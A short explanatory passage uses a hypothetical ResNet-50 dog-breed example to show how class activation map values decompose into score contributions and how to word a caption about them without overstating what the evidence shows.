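In a hypothetical example, a ResNet-50 gives a photograph of a dog on a sofa a score of 14.0 for "Labrador retriever" and 12.5 for "golden retriever". The Labrador map comes from the last 7 × 7 grid, and its position scores add up to 13.7, which is the Labrador score minus the bias of 0.3. The brightest cell lies over the dog's left ear and scores 1.6, the sum of positive products totalling 2.9 and negative products totalling −1.3. The same cell scores 1.5 on the golden retriever map.

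These numbers are exact because only pooling and a linear layer follow. Zeroing the cell would lower the Labrador score by 1.6 and the golden retriever score by 1.5, reducing the gap between them from 1.5 to 1.4. The cell is good evidence for a retriever but does little to distinguish the two breeds. Some of its channels also lower the Labrador score, which the bright colour doesn't show.

The cell's receptive field covers the whole photograph, so it is an inference that the evidence came from the ear. The inference is reasonable if painting over the ear lowers the cell's score to 0.4 while painting over an equally large piece of sofa leaves it at 1.5, though the painted patch may have effects of its own. Calling the largest channel a "floppy-ear detector" is another inference. If the photographs that activate it most strongly include folded leather as well as ears, "hanging folds" may be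 a better name.

An accurate caption would read, "Features in this cell, probably computed mostly from the ear, added 1.6 to the Labrador score and 1.5 to the golden retriever score." The caption "The network recognised the Labrador by its ear" would be misleading because it implies that the ear decided between the two breeds, when the cell favoured the Labrador by only 0.1.
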